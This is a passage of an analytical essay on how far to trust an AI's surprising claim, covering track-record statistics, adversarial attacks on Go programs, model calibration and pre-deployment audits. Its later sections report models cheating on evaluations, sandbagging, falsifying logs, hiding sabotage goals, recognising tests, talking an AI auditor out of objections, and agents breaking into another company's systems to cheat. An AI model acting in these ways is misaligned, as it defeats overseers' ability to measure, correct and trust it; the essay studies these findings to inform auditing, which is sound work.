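- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
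- You have independent reasons that the AI has plausibly not considered, as when you know that someone has broken a leg and a formula predicts he will go to the cinema.

Otherwise, you defer. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the requirements, and that narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical testing come closest.

This rule is very close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which also tells people to stop deferring when a question lies outside the expert's subject, when most other experts disagree, or when they have evidence the expert lacks. When none of the exceptions applies, both philosophers tell you to adopt the verdict, so your own 70% opinion has no effect. That is hard to reconcile with Lange's definition, since someone who combined the AI's output with their own reasons would be 89% sure of the AI's verdict if they had disagreed with it and 98% sure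 if they had agreed.

In one case, Lange's rule even uses less of the evidence than Grundmann's. When four independent people who are each right 70% of the time disagree with the AI, the AI is probably wrong. None of the four is comparable to the AI in reliability, so under Lange's rule you should defer to the AI unless you count them as a single authority. Grundmann's rule lets you count their agreement against the AI.

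Lange also argues that his view keeps human experts in practice because they have to watch for exceptions, but preemptionists have to do that too. And Grundmann points out that what is good for inquiry can differ from what is rational to believe. If the slightly weaker of two philosophers always deferred to the other, their debates would end, but this doesn't show that the weaker one's opinion is better supported. Likewise, a hospital might require its doctors to make their own diagnoses for practice, even if it always acted on the AI's.

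Lange's conditions would stop you from deferring to the AI about tails in Yudkowsky's case, because nobody has validated it on hidden parts of the body and every anatomist disagrees with it. But if humans did share a blind spot, every human authority would disagree with a true report of it. Lange wrote his conditions for settings such as hospitals and trading firms, where one authority can correct another. They determine whether you should defer to the AI, but don't measure how likely its report is to be true.

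### Who is the better judge of this question?

A small advantage in accuracy hardly makes one judge an authority over another. Jäger compares someone who is right 80% of the time with someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors are independent, the first is right in only 53% of their disagreements.

The AI's advantage can also reverse when the subject changes. Suppose you are right 99.9% of the time about plain observations, such as whether there is a chair in the room, and the AI is right 99% of the time. If your errors are independent, the AI will be right in only 9% of your disagreements. It may be far better than you at chemistry, law and finance, but that is no reason to believe it over your own judgement about the chair.

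Constantin and Grundmann take this into account by defining an authority's domain in terms of methods. An astronomer can predict the return of a comet much better than you can, but on a clear night she is no better at seeing whether it is there. If she has said that it will be visible and you can't see it, they allow you to rely on your own eyes. Jäger objects that on this account she would also lose her authority if you did see the comet, even though you had just confirmed her prediction. But this seems harmless if she loses it only on whether the comet is visible tonight and keeps it on when the comet will return.

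You would seem to be the better judge of whether people have tails, since it looks like something you can check by eye, but the AI is also saying that your figure of 99.9% doesn't apply here. People can check that figure only against other human observations, which a shared blind spot would distort in the same way.

To settle the matter, you therefore have to compare the prior probability of the blind spot with the chance of a false report, not just compare two general success rates. You have to use your own reasons to do this, even if you then let the AI's verdict replace them. Telling the AI that you see no tails won't help, because it has already predicted that you would say so.

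## What does a track record show about a claim unlike those tested?

To decide whether to believe the AI about tails, its listener has to estimate how likely it is to make a false report. The obvious evidence is its record of two known errors in about 200 claims, an error rate of about 1%.

### Two errors in 200 claims

A source that is wrong on 3% of claims will make six errors in 200 on average, but it has about a 6% chance of making two or fewer. The builder therefore can't rule out that the AI's real error rate is 3%.

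Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of long-run error rates that fit the record reasonably well. To find the top of a 95% interval, the builder looks for the error rate *p* at which a record this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. Adding up the chances of no errors, one error and two errors gives an equation to solve:

(1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup> + 200*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>199</sup> + 19,900*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>198</sup> = 0.025

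The 19,900 is the number of ways to choose which two of the 200 claims are wrong. The solution, about 3.6%, is the top of the interval. The bottom is about 0.1%, the error rate at which two or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. So the AI's error rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 800 to one in 28.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the AI tends to get whole topics right or wrong, the builder learns less from 200 claims about 20 topics than from 200 unrelated claims, and the true interval is wider.

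The AI says it is 99.9% sure about the tails, and a good record at 99% doesn't show what its 99.9% is worth. For that the builder needs a separate batch of claims made at 99.9%. Suppose that none of them turns out wrong. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the formula that applies. If a program has a chance *p* of failing on each input, its chance of getting through *n* inputs without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the AI errs less than once in 1,000 claims, the builder needs a run so long that a source with exactly that error rate would complete it only 5% of the time:

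0.999<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If the AI makes one mistake, the number of claims needed rises to about 4,700, and with two mistakes it rises to about 6,300. Even a very accurate AI can fail the test. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 claims, and one that errs only once in 10,000 claims still has about a one in four chance.

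### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

This problem is worse for aircraft engineers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

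Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for some time without failing, someone with no prior opinion about it should give it an even chance of running at least that long again without failing. Roughly the same holds for claims, so 3,000 correct answers in a row would give even odds that the next 3,000 are all correct. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to last a million hours must have got nearly all of that confidence from something other than the test.

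The builder may also have corrected the AI after each of its two errors. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so someone has to watch the repaired program run for a long time again to be sure of it. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, so testers would almost never come across any particular one of them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

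Redundant systems would offer a way round this if we knew that they failed independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, and the majority decides, the combination should fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment, because measuring such rare joint failures takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, since some inputs are harder for everyone. A record of 200 claims can't show how often all three of the AI's systems make the same mistake.

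### Claims that nobody could score

All of these calculations assume that the next claim is like the ones already tested. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that tests predict its performance only if the test cases are a fair sample of what it will meet in use. Yudkowsky's 200 claims can't be a fair sample of everything the AI might say, because humans had to be able to check them in order to score them. Testing three million claims would still leave out any fact that humans are unable to notice.

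Suppose the listener considers two theories about the AI. On the first, 99% of the claims it is sure of are correct, whatever the subject. On the second, it is that reliable only where people could correct it during its development, and only 10% of its claims about hidden facts are correct. Both theories predict about 198 correct claims in every 200 on ordinary questions, so that record doesn't favour either. If the listener starts out thinking the theories equally likely, they should expect 54.5% of the AI's claims about hidden facts to be correct, and even a million more successes on ordinary questions wouldn't change that figure.

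The builder may know something about how well the AI's reliability carries over from one subject to another. One way to estimate this is to count subjects instead of claims. Littlewood and Strigini consider a software development method that has succeeded on all *n* projects that used it. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance that it will succeed on the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the AI's claims covered 20 subjects, and it proved reliable in each when first tried there, the same formula gives it a chance of 21/22, or about 95%, of being reliable in another.

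That is good evidence for trusting it on an ordinary twenty-first subject. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that the formula is probably too optimistic, because a new project may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two projects are. Hidden facts about human bodies clearly differ from the other 20 subjects, because humans have never corrected the AI on them.

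It also helps to separate the claims people expected from those they didn't. Most of the 200 were presumably unsurprising. Suppose that only five contradicted what experts believed at the time, and that both errors were among those five. The AI would then have been right about all 195 unsurprising claims but only three of the five surprising ones. With so few cases, its error rate on surprising claims could be anything from about 5% to 85%. In the stock-market example, a fund that keeps making money adds to the AI's record on unsurprising claims but hardly at all to its record on surprising ones.

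### When Go programs and people disagree

Machines have contradicted human experts in well-documented cases in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The winner is clear at the end, so the outcome can show who judged a position better.

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that, according to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About 100 moves later, the stone proved to be in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won. Google reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. That number measures only how unusual the move was, and a terrible move could be just as unlikely. The rest of the game and AlphaGo's four wins in five games vindicated the move.

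Go programs with excellent records have been both right and wrong when their moves looked like mistakes to people. Move 37, which someone might take as a precedent for believing an AI, looked wrong to the best human judges but was right. A few years later, researchers found positions in which Go programs were wrong and ordinary players could see it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo examined about 4,000 possibilities before each move, which made it much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. When it examined ten million, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the same opponent lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger.

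For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. It often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone.

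KataGo's long record had not revealed this fault. Players had been practising with KataGo and using it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before they did. If such a position arose in one ordinary game in 10,000, there would be only about a 26% chance of seeing it even once in 3,000 games, so a program that misjudged it every time could easily have a perfect record.

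KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original opponent soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues gave that opponent more training, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). That paper and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, both examine how the results changed when KataGo searched further before each move.

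| Repair | Games lost to newly trained opponents |
|---|---|
| Practice from dangerous positions, December 2023 version | 65% when examining about 4,000 possibilities a move, 27% with about 65,000 |
| The same, May 2024 version | 56% with about 65,000 |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | 81% to one opponent with about 500, 42% to another with about 65,000 |
| A different type of neural network | Opponents using rings of stones still beat it |

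The repaired programs usually withstood attacks they had already seen, but they lost to slight variations that human players find no harder than the original. This suggests that the programs had learned particular examples rather than what the examples had in common. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It gave away two stones for no good reason, and an opponent exploiting this won 91% of games at a lower search setting.

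The last row of the table suggests that the AI's redundant systems may share a blind spot, since a Go program with a different design had the same one. Human players have also used rings to beat several other Go programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that all these programs learn by playing against themselves. A program trained this way may never face an opponent that plays differently enough to expose its errors.

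Later versions of KataGo may be more robust, but the published evidence doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as an example of what superhuman programs get wrong. It also cites ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled a simple pattern taught to beginners.

When a strong program has disagreed with human experts, it has sometimes been brilliant and sometimes blundered, and neither the experts' first reaction nor the program's confidence shows which. In Go, the players can find out by finishing the game, but a listener who hears the claim about tails has no later result that will settle it.

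It is fair to object that KataGo lost because an opponent steered every game towards its weak spot, whereas nobody is steering Yudkowsky's AI towards the subject of tails. But the listener is considering the strangest thing the AI has ever told him, rather than a randomly chosen claim, and mistakes are likely to be much more common among its strangest claims than among the rest.

### How well current models know when they are right

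Real language models vary greatly in how well calibrated they are, and the subject makes a large difference.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions they had to research and asked how confident they were in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

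*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models with one human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions, scoring each by the squared difference between confidence and truth. Two models did better than the human, but a single tester is weak evidence about people in general. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence.

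The gaps are wider on questions near the limits of human knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. Scale AI, which helps to run it, reports a calibration error computed from the models' stated confidence. This is the square root of the average squared gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about the test, gives the results from February 2026:

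| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |

A model would get Gemini's figures if it claimed to be 96% sure of every answer and was right about 46% of them. However, in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong, and the test's organisers partly confirmed this. Some of the models' confident "errors" may therefore have been correct. This is a small, real example of the trouble Yudkowsky's builder would have marking an AI that knew more than he did.

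Another way to measure self-knowledge is to let models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 39% of the test's factual questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, declining the others. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered 16% correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. Haiku is more trustworthy in the sense that it was wrong on about 22% of all the questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. But when either model answered, it was right only a little over 40% of the time. Someone who has already received a confident answer gains little from the model's tendency to decline other questions.

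In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it succeeded in 10.3% of cases. Its squared-error score, where lower is better, was 0.351. An estimate of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25.

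Part of this may come from how it picked the problems. Anyone who estimates their chances on thousands of problems will be too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others, and a list of the most promising ones will contain many of the overestimates. The same thing can happen when an AI searches its beliefs for a fact that humanity has missed. The candidates it feels surest of will include many it has badly misjudged.

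If a model's overconfidence is steady, its users can correct for it. Someone who knows that GPT-5.6 Sol is right 82% of the time on a certain kind of question when it gives its confidence as 98% can treat that 98% as 82%. But the correction has to come from questions of the same kind, and for some kinds no correction helps. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models the unusual task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence figure was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

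The paper cites work by Xie and others on a possible cause. Training a model to imitate examples tends to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy, while later training that rewards successful answers tends to make it overconfident.

### Test scores and forecasts

The reliability of a track record also depends on how the tests were scored. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

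The result depends heavily on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated. If they count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the model can handle tasks of about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, the figure is over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it based its view of the model's abilities partly on other tests and the long-term trend. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

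A builder who marks an AI's answers himself runs a similar risk. The AI may learn to predict what he will mark as correct, and its score will then measure how well it predicts his opinions. If the AI told him that he had a tail, that would somewhat reduce this suspicion, because an AI that had only learned to agree with him would not say so.

Forecasts are much harder to fake, because when a model gives a probability before an event, there is no answer for it to find or to have memorised. For that reason, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) launched a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters in February. Its professional forecasters were still ahead then, but it projected that AI might overtake them by the middle of 2027.

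AI systems improved quickly after that. An analysis in July by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they had matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of the companies involved, FutureSearch, had also made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting on a prediction market. A developer at another, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

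Even here, luck and selection can affect the results. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, a forecaster who is good but not the best can win by luck, and newspapers write about the gambler who made a fortune, not those who lost $35. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". It treats the AI systems as close to skilled humans but does not conclude that they are equal. When the Forecasting Research Institute said the systems had matched skilled humans, it meant that it could no longer detect a statistically significant difference.

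Forecasting can also show whether reliability carries over to other kinds of question, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several where this is in doubt. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement on such questions. They wouldn't guess how AI systems now compare with an average smart person, but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Questions about causes are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun history with a different election winner. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point after changing one thing.

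Forecasts about AI have been less accurate than most. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this among a series of underestimates. Some experts see nothing wrong with the method. A forecaster who gives many events a 5% chance should expect some of them to happen, and if all the questions depend on how fast AI progresses, many misses may amount to a single mistake. Others suspect that the usual approach of starting from past frequencies works for most subjects but not for AI. Asking more questions of the same kind won't easily settle who is right, because their outcomes all depend on the same trend.

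Long-range forecasts are also hard to test because researchers must wait decades for the results. A claim about a blind spot that all humans share would be harder to test than any of these, because the people who decide how a forecasting question turned out would have the same blind spot.

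## What can an audit of an AI establish?

A track record covers only claims that people could check. An audit can also bear on claims that nobody can check, because it examines how the AI produces its claims and may find a fault in that process. For example, a builder who discovers that his AI invents observations whenever a camera fails has a reason to doubt its report about tails, even though he has learned nothing about tails.

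In Yudkowsky's scenario, the builder wrote the AI's source code and can inspect its thoughts. Nobody has that kind of access to today's systems. Engineers write a program that trains a model, but the model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that the program adjusts during training. No line of code makes the model tell the truth, and nobody can tell whether it will by reading the weights. Yudkowsky could stipulate that his AI has no capacity for rationalisation because its builder never put one in, but a builder today can at most report looking for signs of it and finding none.

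Even source code can mislead someone who reads it. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled a booby-trapped compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It added a secret way into the computer whenever it translated the login program, and it added the same trick to the new compiler whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source code. Someone could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant some faults in a trained model that no practical inspection will find.

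### Four ways to examine a model

The most direct method is to put the model in many situations and watch what it does. AI systems now do much of this work. In Anthropic's tool Petri, for example, one AI turns short instructions into long conversations that test another. These tests show how the model behaves, but only in situations that somebody thought to try. Auditors can also write the first words of the model's answer for it, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own, because a model that has learned to hide something in its answers may not hide it elsewhere.

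Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it. Researchers trained one model to sabotage its developer, and it wrote in its reasoning that sabotage was its real goal. But the text is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, which may reach an answer for reasons it never writes down.

Auditors with access to the weights can study the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They may train a *probe*, a small program that learns to distinguish the activations behind honest answers from those behind dishonest ones. Other software splits the activations into features that people can often recognise and name.

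Finally, auditors can search the text the model learned from. If thousands of documents in it described hidden human tails, the AI's report would have an ordinary explanation.

### Searching for planted faults

To find out how many faults an audit misses, researchers train a fault into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed these *auditing games*, using a model that had learned to pursue a goal and keep it secret. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers therefore had AI agents play instead, since they can start afresh any number of times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and study its activations.

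In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

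In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work (for example, by deleting data) but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs.

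*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. One team trained two models to sandbag by imitating a weaker model. It also made three harmless models, and it could give odd habits, such as using double negatives, to any of the five models to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 hours of working time to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

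| Experiment | Auditor | Planted faults found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | One AI agent | 13% of attempts | None included |
| Hidden goal | Many AI agents pooling their findings | 42% of attempts | None included |
| AuditBench | AI agent that could only chat | 35.5% of attempts | None included |
| AuditBench | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts | None included |
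| Open saboteurs | A person helped by an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sandbagging, first phase | A team of three or four people | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

AuditBench's percentages make auditing look easier than it is, because the agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses about that behaviour. A real auditor first has to decide whether there is anything to find, and if the model is sound, all ten guesses would be false alarms.

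The agent's success also depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the agent with the best tool found it more than 80% of the time. The best tools brought almost no improvement with models that had learned from sample conversations showing the behaviour and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. When a fault in a real AI arose by accident instead of being planted, an auditor can't say which of these cases it resembles.

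Access to the model's activations helped less in AuditBench than one might expect. The best tools generated many varied prompts, and one method of pushing the activations towards honesty cut the agent's success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could receive a good clue and still ignore it, mistake it for noise or fail to draw the right conclusion. In the hidden-goal game, by contrast, studying activations and searching the training data were key to winning. The two results may differ because the researchers planted the faults differently.

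The audit of the open saboteurs had the best result and the easiest task. Working alone, the AI agent pointed to only one of the three. It had also flagged the right conversations for the other two, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious ones. The audit also covered only three saboteurs and two harmless models. An audit that catches only 40% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 6% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 75% of harmless models would still clear both about 6% of the time.

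In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the odd habits misled the auditors so badly that the only model they cleared was a sandbagger. In the second phase, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The auditors caught the sandbagger they had missed but still misjudged three of the five models.

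This kind of training removes the fault more reliably than it detects it, which might be enough for a developer who only wants a model that does its best. It would not help with tails, because someone has to supply the correct answer, and the AI and its builder disagree about what that is.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including five simpler ones from a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal this, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditors.

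### Models that recognise a test

An audit is less informative if the model behaves differently when it notices the auditor. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tested the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3 at different points in a stretch of training meant to make it more capable. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden aims, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it seemed to be facing a test of good behaviour rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

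Earlier work by the two organisations had shown that noticing a test changed how often o3 misbehaved. A model may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. But noticing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In many of the tests, o3 reasoned more and more about how somebody might grade it, yet misbehaved about as often as before.

The written reasoning also became harder to follow. The model began calling whoever might be checking its work "watchers" or a "scoreboard", and it used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with tests or AI safety. The researchers had to read much of the reasoning by hand to spot these uses.

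One test tempted the model to falsify a log. Late in this training, it falsified the log or otherwise misbehaved in 95.2% of cases, and in 54.9% it reasoned about how somebody might check or reward its answer. In the version of o3 that OpenAI released after further training, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about being checked. An auditor who examined only the released model would see the same low figures in either case. Training a model whenever its reasoning looks bad may make this problem worse, because it can teach the model to write better-looking reasoning.

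Test recognition would spoil a track record too, if the AI could tell which of its claims the builder was going to check.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose one in ten AI systems of a certain kind has a hidden fault, and an audit finds 75% of the faults and never flags a sound system. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 have a fault, and the audit finds 75 of them. The other 25 pass, as do the 900 sound systems. The chance that a system that passes has a hidden fault is therefore 25 in 925, or about 2.7%.

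These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how common hidden faults are and none of the experiments gives a detection rate that can safely be applied to a real system. But the figures show that even a good audit might leave the builder far short of the confidence he needs. In the earlier model of a surprising report, the chance that the AI is faulty, *m*, was 0.1%, and a claim with a prior of one in 10,000 ended up with odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. With *m* at 2.7%, those odds fall to about 4 to 1, and the odds for a claim with a prior of one in a million fall from even to about 1 to 27.

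An audit would have to find about 99% of all faults to bring *m* down from 10% to 0.1%. Four audits that each found 75% would be enough, but only if they missed faults independently, so using different kinds of audit helps more than repeating the same one. In AuditBench, an agent that read conversations generated by Petri noticed models that deferred too much to users in 41 cases out of 64, while the chat-only agent noticed 17. The agent using Petri was worse at noticing a planted concern for animal welfare, finding 37 cases to the chat-only agent's 60.

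False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the audit wrongly flagged half of the sound systems, only 450 of them would pass, and a system that passed would have a 5.3% chance of having a hidden fault. A builder might respond to a false alarm by changing the audit until his AI passed. The final result would then be clean whether or not the AI was sound.

An audit's value also depends on which faults it misses. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faulty systems produce random nonsense, which would almost never be the claim about tails. The other 20 have a hidden aim that gives each of them a one in 100 chance of making that claim. If the audit catches 70 of the first group and five of the second, it has found 75% of the faulty systems. But 15 of the 20 with the hidden aim remain, so a system that passed is only about a fifth less likely to make this false claim than a system was before the audit. In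 the earlier model, the audit has lowered *m* but raised *k*, the chance that a faulty AI would say exactly this.

Most of these audits look for bad aims and bad conduct, so a clean result supports an AI's sincerity more than its competence.

### Who does the auditing

An AI auditor can read far more than a person can, but the system it is auditing may be able to persuade it to change its verdict. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases. In one kind of case, an AI tried to approve a model for release even though the model had done poorly for some small-business customers and company policy required disclosing or fixing such a weakness first. A second AI, acting as auditor, noticed the gap. The first AI then explained its view without offering new evidence, and in 12% of cases an auditor that had objected changed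 its verdict to compliant. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%. In 25 cases where the first AI had no chance to reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision.

This was a single experiment on cases the blogger designed to be doubtful, but it bears on Yudkowsky's AI, which has an explanation ready for its listener's objections. Strange Loop Canon considers a rule that an auditor should drop an objection only if the other side supplies the missing evidence or the auditor openly explains why it is no longer needed. The blogger thinks the rule may be too strict, since a good argument can sometimes change how one should read the same facts.

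Human auditors have other reasons to give way. The post cites a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors wrote less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. Yudkowsky's builder is in a worse position because he is auditing his own work.

AI companies have mostly audited themselves too, with some outside help. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Specialist organisations often saw a model only when it was finished, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose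 much earlier in development.

### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic acted on its promise in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave such access to a team from METR and wanted its evaluators to close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand about its systems. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models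 are built. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, though it can insist on removing certain narrow kinds of information. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval before they publish. This matters to anyone who takes the absence of a bad report as a good sign. If companies in the earlier example blocked 30 of the 75 reports of a fault, 55 of the 955 systems without a published report of a fault would be faulty, and the chance of a hidden fault would be 5.8% instead of 2.7%.

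Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, so its choice of the consultancy Accenture has attracted attention. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

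OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest of OpenAI's training runs that reward a model for success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' activations but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

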